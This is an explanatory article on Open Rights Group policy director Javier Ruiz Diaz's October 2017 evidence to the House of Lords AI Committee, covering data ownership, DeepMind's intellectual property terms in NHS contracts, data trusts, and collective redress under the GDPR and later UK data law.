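# Javier Ruiz Diaz's Evidence for Open Rights Group to the House of Lords AI Committee

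## The inquiry and the witness, June to October 2017

On 31 October 2017 Javier Ruiz Diaz, policy director of the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, gave oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee was four months into an inquiry on AI and its effects on society. He told the peers that ownership was the wrong way to think about data. He objected to contracts in which DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, claimed exclusive rights over the results of its work with National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts. When a member asked each witness for a single recommendation, he chose public procurement. He wanted the committee to press for public bodies' purchases of AI to be fair, bring a public benefit and respect individuals' rights.

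### The committee and its timetable

The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. Its select committees are small groups of members who investigate a subject. They collect written evidence, question witnesses (usually in public) and publish a report with recommendations, to which the Government by convention replies in writing. A committee cannot make law, and ministers can reject its recommendations or fail to reply in time. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* describes a recent example. A committee of both Houses reported on 14 September 2026 that the UK needed an AI Bill to protect human rights, and the Government's deadline for replying passed without any commitment.

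The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 to study what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society, and gave it until 31 March 2018 to report. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the thirteen-member committee. On 19 July the committee invited anyone with views on the subject to send written submissions by 6 September. Its *Call for evidence* (2017) contains eleven questions. The committee strongly preferred submissions of no more than six pages and asked for "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples.

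Much of what the peers asked Ruiz Diaz in October was already in that document. One question was about the data monopolies of large corporations and how to manage data for the public good. Another was whether and how the state should regulate AI. Data ownership was a minor topic, one of several that respondents might raise when discussing how to prepare the public for AI. By the autumn it was prominent enough to be the title of the notice for the October hearing, UK Parliament's *Who should own your data?* (2017).

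*AI in the UK* (2018), the final report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, records that the committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also made visits, the first to DeepMind's London offices on 13 September, seven weeks before Ruiz Diaz criticised the company's contracts in front of them. The report was ordered to be printed on 13 March 2018 and was published on 16 April.

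### Open Rights Group and its policy director

Ruiz Diaz introduced Open Rights Group to the peers as a grass-roots organisation working on all aspects of digital technology, including privacy, access to information, intellectual property and anything else where fairness or individual rights might be at stake. UK Parliament's notice had described it more narrowly, as a non-profit organisation protecting privacy and free speech online. His broader description fits his evidence better, since much of what he said about the NHS concerned intellectual property and public value, which privacy law does little to address. As policy director he spoke for the organisation, usually as "we", and told the committee that it was then doing a lot of work on the Data Protection Bill. Open Rights Group calls him Javier Ruiz on its own pages. He later moved to Amnesty International UK, and appeared before the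 Joint Committee on Human Rights as its Technology and Human Rights Lead.

### The Hall–Pesenti review

Two policy documents informed the questions on 31 October. The newer, a review of how to grow the UK's AI industry, had been published sixteen days earlier. Ministers had announced it in March 2017 as part of their Digital Strategy. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, led the review. In a press release the UK government (2017) called it independent, though civil servants staffed it. Pesenti told the committee in December that the reviewers had about five months, and that the advice they received on how ambitious to be changed "every other day", depending on which of two ministries or the Prime Minister's office these officials had been talking to. He saw the review as a first step.

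The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists eighteen proposals: three on access to data, six on skills, three on research and six on the uptake of AI. The first is for Government and industry to develop "data trusts", by which Hall and Pesenti meant repeatable frameworks of terms under which one organisation shares data with another. For example, a hospital that holds scans and a small company that wants to train software on them would otherwise have to negotiate security, permitted uses and who gains from the results from scratch each time. With a data trust, they would start from terms that others had already tried. The stated purpose was to make such exchanges secure and "mutually beneficial", meaning beneficial to the organisation that holds the data and the one that wants to use it. The recommendation gives no role to the people the data describes, and Ruiz Diaz's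 doubts about it began with that omission.

Hall and Pesenti also proposed a framework for how organisations should explain decisions made by AI and the processes and services it delivers, to improve transparency and accountability. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, would develop it with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for data science. The reviewers wanted the Turing Institute to become the national institute for AI as well.

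On skills, the reviewers wanted industry to pay for a master's programme with a first intake of 300 students, and Government and universities to create at least 200 more PhD places. They also proposed conversion courses for graduates of other subjects, online courses, an international fellowship scheme and efforts to make the workforce more diverse. Pesenti told the committee that the number of PhD places had kept changing during drafting. He also thought it a serious problem that UK pupils could give up mathematics before 18, but the reviewers did not address the school curriculum because officials had warned them not to. None of the six recommendations on skills mentions ethics, an omission that Ruiz Diaz raised.

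None of the eighteen recommendations proposes safeguards for public bodies that buy AI. Hall and Pesenti wanted the Government to prepare the public sector for the technology and to fund projects using public sector data, so they expected the state to buy more from AI companies and supply more to them. Their recommendations do not discuss what the state should ask for in return. Ruiz Diaz therefore addressed a gap in the review when he chose procurement as his one recommendation.

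### The Data Protection Bill and the GDPR

The other document was a bill then before Parliament. It related to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to take effect on 25 May 2018. An EU regulation binds organisations in every member state directly, without a national statute, and the UK was still a member in 2017. But the GDPR left some choices to national legislatures, such as whether to create certain exemptions and whether to let organisations bring complaints for people who had not instructed them. Open Rights Group was campaigning on the second point.

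The Data Protection Bill made those choices for the UK. It also replaced the Data Protection Act 1998 and set rules for areas the GDPR didn't cover, such as the work of the intelligence services. Brexit gave the Bill a further purpose, because once outside the EU, the UK would want the European Commission to find its data protection "adequate" so that personal data could keep flowing from the EU without extra safeguards. Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International, who sat beside Ruiz Diaz, told the peers that failing to get that finding would definitely harm the country's AI industry.

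Terms from data protection law recur in the evidence. Personal data is information relating to an identifiable living person, and the data subject is that person. A blood test result filed under a patient number instead of a name is still personal data if someone can connect the number to the patient. Data protection law applies only to personal data. In its written evidence to the committee, the ICO (2017) likewise limited its interest in AI to the processing of personal data. Questions such as who profits from a piece of software, or whether a public body has made a bad deal, fall largely outside the scope of this law.

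A solely automated decision is one that a computer system reaches without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Software that rejects an online loan application by itself makes a solely automated decision. The article generally does not cover a refusal by a loan officer who weighs the software's score along with other facts and is free to depart from it. If the officer merely signs off whatever the software recommends, the decision still counts as solely automated.

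Privacy Laws & Business's *PL&B brings your concerns on the Data Protection Bill* describes a meeting at Parliament on the same day between data protection specialists and five peers, with Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman, leading the group's scrutiny of the Bill. A witness on 31 October therefore had two ways to influence policy. The committee might adopt a point in its report the following spring, or its chairman might raise the point in debates on the Bill, which Parliament could still amend.

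### The session of 31 October

The committee met in Committee Room 3 and heard two panels, the first from 3.30pm. The first panel consisted of Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner; Sandra Wachter, a researcher in data ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute; and Mercedes Bunz, a media scholar at the University of Westminster. They spent much of their hour discussing the power of the largest technology companies. Denham called information monopolies "a vexing problem" and, according to The Register's *Competition law could help solve data-slurping monopolies, peers told* (2017), argued that competition authorities should take the lead because data protection law does little to constrain a company that collects large amounts of data lawfully.

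Ruiz Diaz followed on the second panel. Kaltheuner led Privacy International's work on private companies' exploitation of data. The third witness, Olivier Thereaux, was head of technology at the Open Data Institute. The institute, founded in 2012 by Sir Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and the AI researcher Sir Nigel Shadbolt, helps companies and governments to use data better. All thirteen members of the committee attended, compared with eleven at a session on cybersecurity four weeks later and nine when Pesenti gave evidence in December.

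The three witnesses agreed on most of the large questions. All rejected the idea of owning data, and none wanted a new regulator for AI. This agreement meant that nobody tested Ruiz Diaz's criticism of the DeepMind contracts during the session. Neither DeepMind nor an NHS trust was on the panel, and the chairman asked only whether Ruiz Diaz objected to the contracts' wide terms, which he said he did. The peers could still read DeepMind's side in the written evidence it sent them.

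Ruiz Diaz had prepared his argument on intellectual property at the greatest length, but he had the least chance to finish it. A bell calling members to vote interrupted him in the middle of this first answer. When the peers returned, the chairman let him add a little about DeepMind before cutting him off and moving on.

### The written and oral record

The main source for what he said is the official transcript in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, where the session covers questions 65 to 75. Witnesses received a copy a few days after the session so that they could correct errors. The chairman also invited them to send supplementary written evidence to clarify or add to anything.

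Open Rights Group submitted no written evidence. Appendix 2 of the committee's report lists every witness, with two asterisks for those who gave both oral and written evidence and one for those who gave oral evidence but "did not submit any written evidence". Each written submission has a reference number beginning with "AIC". Ruiz Diaz and Open Rights Group have one asterisk and no number, as does the Open Data Institute. Privacy International has two asterisks and the number AIC0207. Its *Submission of evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* (Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben, 2017) is dated 6 September, the day of the deadline. The list also includes second submissions, such as one from the health privacy group medConfidential, so a later submission by Open Rights Group ought to appear in it.

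Open Rights Group published Ruiz Diaz's briefing notes as *Brief for oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee*. They are working notes, and one sentence about procurement oversight bodies is unfinished. Their eight headings correspond closely to eight of the ten questions that the peers asked after the introductions. The committee normally told witnesses beforehand which topics were likely to come up, and Ruiz Diaz mentioned at the end of the session that he had thought about the final question since getting the email.

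| Question | Asked by | Subject | In the briefing notes | Did Ruiz Diaz answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | Lord Clement-Jones | Who should own data | Yes, at greatest length | Yes |
| 67 | Bishop of Oxford | The Hall–Pesenti review | Yes | Yes |
| 68 | Baroness Rock | The Data Protection Bill | Yes | Yes |
| 69 | Lord St John of Bletso | An AI regulator or watchdog | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | Lord Levene | Using data for the public good | Yes | Yes |
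| 71 | Lord Levene | Technical ways to protect privacy | Left to Privacy International | No |
| 72 | Lord Hollick | Terms for the use of public data | No heading | Yes |
| 73 | Lord Giddens | Facial recognition | No heading | No |
| 74 | Lord Puttnam | Unintended prejudice in data | Left to Privacy International, with one point added | Yes |
| 75 | Viscount Ridley | One recommendation | Yes | Yes |

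The notes contain arguments that he never made aloud, including a discussion of who counts as the author of a computer-generated work. Open Rights Group presents them as his preparation, and no available document shows that the committee received them. They are good evidence of what he thought and what his organisation wanted to tell the public. Only the transcript can establish what he told the peers, and a similarity between the notes and the committee's later report does not show that the notes influenced it.

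## Data ownership, intellectual property and NHS contracts, October 2017

Lord Clement-Jones began by asking who should own data, and whether individuals could own everything they generate. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Ruiz Diaz answered first and said that a framework of rights already applies to data and that the idea of ownership is not useful. His briefing notes list the parts of that framework as intellectual property, contracts, confidentiality and the rules on personal data. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gave nearly the same list in a 2022 consultation paper. According to the summary in Linklaters' *Digital Assets*, the Commission wrote that information is not in itself an asset, and that the law controls what people do with it through confidentiality, intellectual property, data protection and the right to sue over misuse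 of private information.

Ruiz Diaz's only argument to the peers against data ownership was a court ruling, but the other two witnesses gave reasons of principle. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute pointed out that two people can hold the same data without it losing value for either, and that the record of a phone call concerns both callers. Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International worried that people who owned their data could sell it, and she did not want privacy to become a luxury.

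### What the Court of Appeal decided

The ruling was *Your Response v Datateam*, a Court of Appeal judgment of March 2014. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber database. Datateam became dissatisfied with the service, and the companies disputed the fees. Your Response stopped work and denied Datateam access to the database until Datateam paid. It claimed a lien, the right that lets a garage keep a car until the owner pays for the repairs.

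A lien depends on possession. Your Response argued that the database existed physically on its servers, and that anyone who controls a thing and can shut others out possesses it. All three judges disagreed, holding that a company can control electronic information without legally possessing it. They also held that Your Response had broken its contract by withholding a copy. Lord Justice Davis, quoted in Out-Law's *Information held in electronic databases not property which can be possessed*, said that a new kind of lien could put other creditors at a disadvantage in an insolvency, and that treating a database as tangible property might affect the law of theft.

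Ruiz Diaz told the peers that this case had established in law that owning data was "not the way to go". The court decided a narrower question, whether a supplier had a right to withhold a database. Neither side had asked it whether a person can own data. In *Information is Still Not Property* (SCL, 2014), the lawyer Mark Anderson separates the ruling that the lien does not extend to databases from the wider principle that English law does not recognise pure information as property. He cites a 2012 judgment that had already confirmed the wider principle. In *Datateam*, that principle appears most clearly in the reasoning of Lord Justice Floyd, who gave it as a further ground for caution.

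Ruiz Diaz described the law roughly correctly but claimed the case decided more than it did. He was more precise in his notes, where he wrote that "pure data as such" cannot be owned. In both places he referred to the UK, although the Court of Appeal's rulings bind courts only in England and Wales.

Lord Justice Floyd distinguished information from the physical medium that holds it and from the rights it gives rise to, such as copyright and database right. The medium and the rights are property, but the information never has been. A hospital can own the server that holds a patient's blood test results, and may have a database right in its whole collection of results, but it does not own the fact that the patient's kidney function fell. A company can therefore acquire valuable exclusive rights around health data even though nobody owns the data, so Ruiz Diaz still had to explain who should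 hold those rights.

### The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025

Parliament has since legislated on digital property. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as gold bars, and things in action, such as debts, which a creditor can enforce only through the courts. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, in force since 2 December 2025, allows a thing to be property even if it fits neither category. The change mainly helps people who hold crypto-tokens.

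In the Lords' *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2025), Lord Clement-Jones, who had asked the question about ownership in 2017, said that the Bill "does not make digital assets property" and only removes a legal barrier. The UK government explained in its factsheet, *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill*, that the courts would decide case by case which assets qualify.

One likely test is whether the thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another's. A crypto-token meets this test because its holder cannot spend it twice, but an ordinary file does not, since anyone with access can copy it. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, concluded in its 2023 report, *Digital Assets*, that digital files as currently designed cannot attract property rights. The following year it added that it did not expect pure information ever to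 fall within the new category, as Out-Law's *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* reports. Thereaux had put much the same test to the peers in 2017. Ruiz Diaz's claim that nobody owns data as such therefore still holds under the Act, and the Commission's work supports it more firmly than *Datateam* did.

### Open source and machine learning

Giving up ownership makes it harder for a campaigner to defend the public interest through intellectual property, as Open Rights Group was used to doing. Ruiz Diaz gave the peers the examples of open-source licences for publicly funded software and open-access journals for publicly funded research. An open-source licence works because the copyright holder grants everyone permission to use the software. The same approach doesn't work for patient records, because nobody owns the information in them and a hospital that published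 them under a free licence would breach its patients' confidentiality. Ruiz Diaz told the committee that this was a difficult problem and did not claim to have solved it.

Ruiz Diaz said that the line between data and software was increasingly blurred, so campaigners could no longer just ask for open source and add a separate framework for the data. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, and the data it processes does not change them. A machine learning system derives its rules from examples and stores them as numbers called parameters or weights. Someone who receives only the code gets the learning procedure but none of what the system learned. The bell rang for the vote before Ruiz Diaz could present his best evidence for the point, which was in his notes. An engineer at a leading AI company had told Open Rights Group that the company could not fully share what its system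 learned without sharing the whole model.

One unnamed engineer is weak evidence, though the technical observation is sound. What a model has learned is spread across its parameters, and a single insight usually can't be extracted. But the code, parameters and training records are still separate files, so a hospital and a company can divide them by contract. Because of the blurring, they need to settle the division explicitly, and the outcome will depend on which has more bargaining power.

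### DeepMind's claim to Developed IP

When the peers returned, Ruiz Diaz discussed the contracts that DeepMind had been signing with NHS trusts. He said the company claimed "exclusive ownership of any and all developed IP", a term that covered software, inventions, designs, data, techniques and know-how. He complained that nobody really knew what these outputs would look like. In the notes he asked what specific intellectual property the work created, "if any", and doubted that every output of a computerised process could count as intellectual property.

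The case he had cited a few minutes earlier supports that doubt. Data and know-how are largely information, which English law does not treat as property. Anderson concluded from *Datateam* that people drafting contracts should avoid meaningless statements, such as that the "Results" belong to the "Sponsor". But a trust that signs such a term may still be promising not to use the results or pass them on. According to the Law Commission's report, property rights are in principle good against the whole world, while other rights bind only someone who has taken on a legal duty. DeepMind's claim to own data was therefore weaker than it looked against outsiders, but it could still be effective against the hospital that had signed.

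The best known of DeepMind's hospital partners was the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. On 30 September 2015 the trust made an agreement with Google UK Limited, a DeepMind affiliate, under which DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial records identifying patients who had come for treatment in the previous five years. From 18 November DeepMind used the records for safety testing of Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports that the ICO found in 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. The ICO required the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices.

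An academic study described by the University of Cambridge called the mistakes "inexcusable". It found that the agreement's stated purposes were much less specific than monitoring kidney patients and included open-ended references to improving services. DeepMind (2017) conceded that the agreement could have been much more detailed, and that it had been wrong to think of Streams as technology for clinicians without also answering to patients and the public. By then, a fuller contract had replaced the first. In a reply to a freedom of information request, the National Data Guardian (2017) dates it to 10 November 2016 and notes that the published version is redacted.

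The ICO's finding gives Ruiz Diaz limited support, because it was against the Royal Free and concerned how the hospital had supplied patient records. He would have had the same objection to the ownership terms if DeepMind had received every record lawfully. His objection was also mostly about the future. DeepMind (2016) had said that it or other developers might later build AI-enabled tools on the infrastructure behind Streams. Ruiz Diaz acknowledged in the notes that DeepMind had so far published its insights in openly available research papers, but he was unsure what it would do later.

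The hospitals' counterparty changed when Google absorbed DeepMind's health division. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* lists five trusts that signed contracts with Google, including the Royal Free. Only Yeovil opted out. A Royal Free spokesperson said in Digital Health's *Royal Free* that the trust would always control the data it shared and that nothing would change without its consent. That reassurance covers patient data but does not address who owns what a company develops from it.

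### The kidney injury algorithm

In his notes, though not in front of the committee, Ruiz Diaz gave the example of a standard NHS algorithm that helps hospitals detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, consistently. Several expert committees had agreed on the algorithm. He thought it would be very difficult for anyone to establish ownership of it and restrict its use.

Suppose that DeepMind then trains a system on a trust's patient records and produces a better version of the algorithm, which any hospital could use in its original form. The new version would depend largely on patients' test results and NHS resources, and perhaps on the committees' earlier work. Under the terms Ruiz Diaz described, DeepMind would claim all the intellectual property in it, and the trust could use it or share it with a neighbouring hospital only as far as DeepMind's licence allowed.

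Under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For the new kidney algorithm, the obvious candidate is DeepMind, which would have designed the system and run the training. Ruiz Diaz objected that this approach recognises the programmer or the user and ignores the data. He argued that the more a system learns from data, the less the original programmer contributes to its output. He wanted the "arrangements necessary" to include the role of the data, and saw a similar problem with inventors in patent law.

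That reading is at least arguable for a hospital, because assembling years of records and making them available for training is an arrangement without which the algorithm could not exist. A patient who gave a blood sample made no such arrangement, so Ruiz Diaz's reading would give institutions a share of the rights but exclude the people in the records. It also depends on the output being a "work", and he noticed himself that the output may be data in a form that copyright law would not recognise as one.

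Even if a trust were found to be the author, it could have signed away the copyright in its contract. Ruiz Diaz warned in the notes that contracts can bypass intellectual property law by assigning most of the commercial benefit to the developer. Section 9(3) would matter most where the parties had left ownership open, which DeepMind had not done.

The section is still law in December 2026, but the Government would prefer to remove it. Ministers consulted on copyright and AI between December 2024 and February 2025 and presented their conclusions to Parliament on 18 March 2026 in the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The consultation showed that the provision was uncertain and that few people relied on it, according to Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. The Government did not commit to repeal, and a commentary, *UK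 Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes its position as keeping the section under review. The commentator expects that repeal would deny protection to purely AI-generated works but leave it possible for AI-assisted ones. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister that the Government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister is responsible.

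Repeal would give Ruiz Diaz only part of what he wanted. If the new kidney algorithm had no human author, neither DeepMind nor the trust could claim copyright in it as a computer-generated work, and the trust would lose the argument about "arrangements". DeepMind could still keep the parameters secret and hold the trust to its contract, so hospitals might still be unable to use the algorithm freely even though nobody owned it.

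### Inspection, temporary exclusivity and procurement

Ruiz Diaz accepted in the notes that investments in AI might deserve some protection. He suggested two ways to combine that protection with public access, but didn't have time to mention either to the peers. One was for companies to let people inspect their proprietary software under certain conditions, without giving them any right to use it. He took the idea from computer security, where the established practice is to trust software that outsiders can inspect fully.

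A trained model is harder to inspect. Ruiz Diaz noted that replicating results could require the data as well as the algorithm, and with patient records this raises the confidentiality problem again. Thereaux told the peers that publishing a neural network's weights reveals nothing about what it does or why. An inspector would have to run the model on test cases, which requires suitable data.

He also suggested temporary exclusivity, modelled on biological medicines. Makers of certain medicines disclose their trial data so that others can check it, but nobody else may exploit it commercially for a fixed period. In the kidney example, DeepMind would disclose the improved algorithm and have the sole right to profit from it for some years, after which any hospital or company could use it. Ruiz Diaz did not say how long the period should last or who would enforce it. The comparison is rather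 generous to the developer, because a drug company normally pays for its trials, whereas the NHS had already paid to create its records while treating patients. If exclusivity rewards the cost of producing data, the hospital has a claim to it as well.

Government procurement was the only remedy Ruiz Diaz proposed to the committee. He called it a restrained and realistic choice because Parliament could directly affect what government does, while regulating the private sector or technology in the abstract would be harder. When he discussed procurement in the session, he mentioned fairness, public benefit and individual rights but not intellectual property, so a peer who heard only the session could easily have missed the link between his first answer and his last. He was more specific in the notes, where he argued that procurement rules for AI should take account of the data a public body contributes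 and who captures the benefits, and that contracts should be less one-sided on intellectual property than DeepMind's.

Another difficulty with relying on procurement is that rules written for purchases might not fit a deal in which a hospital supplies records to a company in return for software. Ruiz Diaz mentioned public-private partnerships alongside procurement in the notes, but he did not explain how the same rules would cover both.

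### Who creates the value

Lord Hollick asked whether public bodies might hand over very valuable information for a few pennies to people who would then make a lot of money from it. Ruiz Diaz replied that public bodies did not seem to understand the value of their data and were almost "begging the IT companies". He said the ICO could judge whether a deal was fair to the individuals affected but was not set up to defend the public sector's financial interest. In the notes he argued that the NHS was in a stronger position than it realised, since AI had advanced only because of the amount of data now available. Mike Lynch, another witness to the inquiry, wrote that he feared AI companies would get unique NHS data for nothing and then hold the health service "to ransom" when they sold it the resulting systems.

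The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents employers, disagreed. The House of Lords AI Committee quotes the CBI's view that data has "no intrinsic value in its raw sense" and that its value comes from expertise in processing and applying it. The CBI opposed interference with freedom of contract and argued that businesses that pay to build and maintain datasets have a right to seek a return.

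This only partly answers Ruiz Diaz. A kidney algorithm requires both records and engineers to train it, so neither side can claim the whole result on the ground that it created the value. The CBI also said that commercial use of a dataset leaves the same data free for social uses. That is true of the records, but an exclusive right over the results can still prevent the hospital from using what the company learned.

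Thereaux had the opposite worry. Near the end of the session, he returned to the exchange with Lord Hollick and said that putting a financial value on data was problematic, especially for public services. He argued that these services should deliver value, but not necessarily by selling data to raise revenue. He preferred to think of public data as infrastructure, with common standards and safe access. Ruiz Diaz had not proposed a price, but he had talked about the value of data without saying what form the return should take, and a hospital could reasonably interpret that as advice to charge. Neither witness suggested giving the whole NHS a right to use any algorithm developed from its records, which would provide a return without selling the data.

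Ruiz Diaz's concern about competition was that public bodies had a weak bargaining position and companies obtained exclusive rights from them. He listed competition among the issues that go beyond data protection. In the notes he also proposed an independent expert body, and wanted competition to be one of the grounds for a formal investigation if that body could not get enough information. But he did not define a market or accuse DeepMind of abusing a dominant position. He came closest to describing market power in a joke he repeated to the peers, that most AI meetings start with someone declaring a conflict of interest because they are about to work for DeepMind.

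## Individual rights, transparency and regulators, October 2017

After the exchange on ownership, the Bishop of Oxford asked whether the Hall–Pesenti review went far enough. Ruiz Diaz replied that it had many positive points but was mainly about growing the AI sector. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he thought the reviewers had possibly given too little attention to cases where "we perhaps should not do AI" or should not have access to the data. He wrote more bluntly in his notes that Hall and Pesenti had recognised problems with access to data but presented them as obstacles to overcome, when some might be reasons to stop a programme.

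He gave no example of a programme that ought to stop, though Kaltheuner came closer to giving one. She had read in the written submissions that the police wanted to use AI for all sorts of purposes, and she pointed out that the knowledge AI creates is "inherently probabilistic". She wanted a separate discussion of where people would accept such knowledge and where they would prefer other evidence. She was also more generous to the reviewers, whose brief was to find out how the industry could grow and who had inevitably left some areas underexplored.

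### Data trusts and civil society

Ruiz Diaz told the peers that he would be suspicious of moving data into a trust and then asking people to believe it was safe there. He said that if a small company wanted to use the data, the people whose data it was would want to know what the company would do with it. The data trust Hall and Pesenti had proposed was a set of terms, which a hospital could adopt without moving its scans. His notes described the idea more accurately, as a framework, but his objection applies to a framework too. Standard terms make it easier for many companies to use the same records, and a patient who knows only that the terms exist does not know which companies have used their scan or why.

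The GDPR already partly meets this demand. An organisation that obtains personal data from a third party must normally tell the people concerned what it is doing with the data, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A data trust would not have removed that duty, but the exemption could matter a great deal for a large set of old hospital records.

Ruiz Diaz's briefing notes contain two further criticisms that he did not make aloud. He thought a data trust should settle who benefits from the data, a question the reviewers had treated as an afterthought to commercial exploitation. He also complained that their proposals for aligning public bodies and other stakeholders gave consumers and citizens no voice through civil society organisations. Pesenti's evidence in December supports the second criticism. When Baroness Rock asked him who should sit on the review's proposed AI council,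 he said a mix of industry, academia and government.

Thereaux thought data trusts might not go far enough. He said companies were not sharing data as openly as AI required, and needed an incentive as well as a mechanism. His institute was working with seven large pharmaceutical companies that had agreed to share data on antimicrobial resistance because the threat was so serious. Seven years later, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), Lord Clement-Jones was still asking for legislation. He told peers that they had been discussing data trusts since the Hall–Pesenti review and that the Bill before them contained nothing to support data-sharing communities.

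### Clause 173 and Article 80 of the GDPR

When Baroness Rock asked about the Data Protection Bill, Ruiz Diaz singled out clause 173, which concerned organisations that act for data subjects. Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person instruct a non-profit body to act for them, and Article 80(2) lets each member state decide whether such a body may also act without instructions. The Government had included only the first provision in the Bill. Open Rights Group explained in a briefing for peers that either provision allows the body to complain to the regulator, take the regulator to court over its handling of a complaint, and sue the organisation that broke the rules.

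Ruiz Diaz wanted the second as well, because people might not be aware that anyone was processing their data. He thought this particularly relevant to AI. If an employer's software marked down job applicants from certain postcodes, a rejected applicant would have no reason to suspect the software, so she would not ask anyone to complain on her behalf. A researcher who compared hundreds of applications might find the pattern, but under Article 80(1) no organisation could exercise the applicants' rights until one of them came forward. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben had also written that people often don't know a company is profiling them, which makes it difficult to correct what the company has inferred.

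Open Rights Group's briefing used the non-AI example of Olive Cooke, a pensioner to whom charities were sending more than 2,000 mailings a year. In a sample of 99 charities, 70 had obtained her details from a third party, so she had never given them her address and might not have known how to make them delete it. The briefing also drew a comparison with consumer law, under which Which? could already go to court to protect consumers collectively.

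The issue came up in the Lords on 22 November, three weeks after the session. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017) reproduces the debate. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, for Labour, moved an amendment to add Article 80(2), and Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman, strongly supported it. He cited a letter in that morning's *Daily Telegraph* from Which?, Age UK, Privacy International and Open Rights Group. He was arguing for what Ruiz Diaz had asked of him, but several organisations were campaigning for it at the same time, so the session may have made no difference.

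Lord Ashton of Hyde, the minister, refused the amendment. He said that the Bill was based on consent, and that the amendment would let organisations act for people regardless of what those people wanted. His objection does not address the concern Ruiz Diaz raised about people who could neither give nor refuse consent because they didn't know that anything had happened. Lord Ashton's worry about unwanted representation was reasonable, but a right to opt out would have dealt with it.

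In *Why We Need Collective Redress For Data Protection*, a post for Privacy International, Anna Fielder answered the minister with a Gallup survey in which 87% of UK consumers said they would be more willing to defend their rights if they could join others. The survey is evidence that people like to act together, but it does not show that they want an organisation to act for them without being asked.

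### The 2018 Act and the Government's review

Privacy Laws & Business' *Government tables new amendments to Data Protection Bill* reports that, after lobbying by consumer groups, ministers agreed to review the question later but maintained that the opt-in model was right and sufficient. The Data Protection Act 2018 reflects this compromise. Section 187 covers organisations that act on a person's instructions. Section 189 required ministers to review the merits of Article 80(2) within 30 months, and section 190 allows them to introduce it afterwards by regulations, which Parliament must approve. The regulations could let people stop an organisation from acting for them.

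The review received 345 written responses, and the UK Government (2021) concluded that the case for new legislation was not strong enough. Ministers feared more litigation, higher insurance premiums and extra work for the courts and the ICO. They also saw no strong evidence that the ICO was failing to investigate serious breaches. The ICO had looked into live facial recognition and the police's extraction of data from mobile phones after non-profit organisations raised concerns, even though no one had expressly instructed them to do so.

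This was the Government's best argument, because it meant that an organisation could already alert the regulator to a hidden AI system without first finding a victim. But the ICO can choose not to pursue the matter, and an organisation that no data subject has instructed cannot use a data subject's rights to challenge that choice. The ICO also cannot award compensation. It broadly supported the intention behind Article 80(2), which could help people who were unaware of a breach, and suggested that ministers might start with children.

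Open Rights Group's later paper, *DUA Bill*, expresses much less confidence in the regulator. The organisation writes that in 2021–22 the ICO received more than 40,000 complaints but served no GDPR enforcement notices and issued four GDPR fines, totalling £633,000. These figures make it harder to argue that the ICO can substitute for independent action, although formal penalties are an incomplete measure of a regulator's work.

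The Government also mentioned *Lloyd v Google*, in which one man sought to sue on behalf of about four million people. Ministers thought the case showed that a form of collective action might succeed under existing court rules. In November 2021 the Supreme Court ruled against him because he could not claim damages for everyone without proving what had happened to each person. The Government has not revisited its decision in response.

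In 2024 Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch proposed an amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, that would have required ministers to use the section 190 power within three months. Baroness Jones was then in opposition, but by the end of the year she was the minister taking the next data Bill through the Lords. The resulting Act did not impose the deadline. Ministers can still choose whether to use the power, and in 2026 an organisation still needs a person's instructions before it can exercise that person's rights.

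### Explanation and accountability

Ruiz Diaz wrote in his notes, without elaborating, that the GDPR gives people "very limited" rights to an explanation and to object to automated profiling. The main provision on explanation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether that meant the reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit scoring case that a person can demand an explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. His assessment now looks too pessimistic for the EU, but the question remains open in the UK, where the ruling does not bind the courts.

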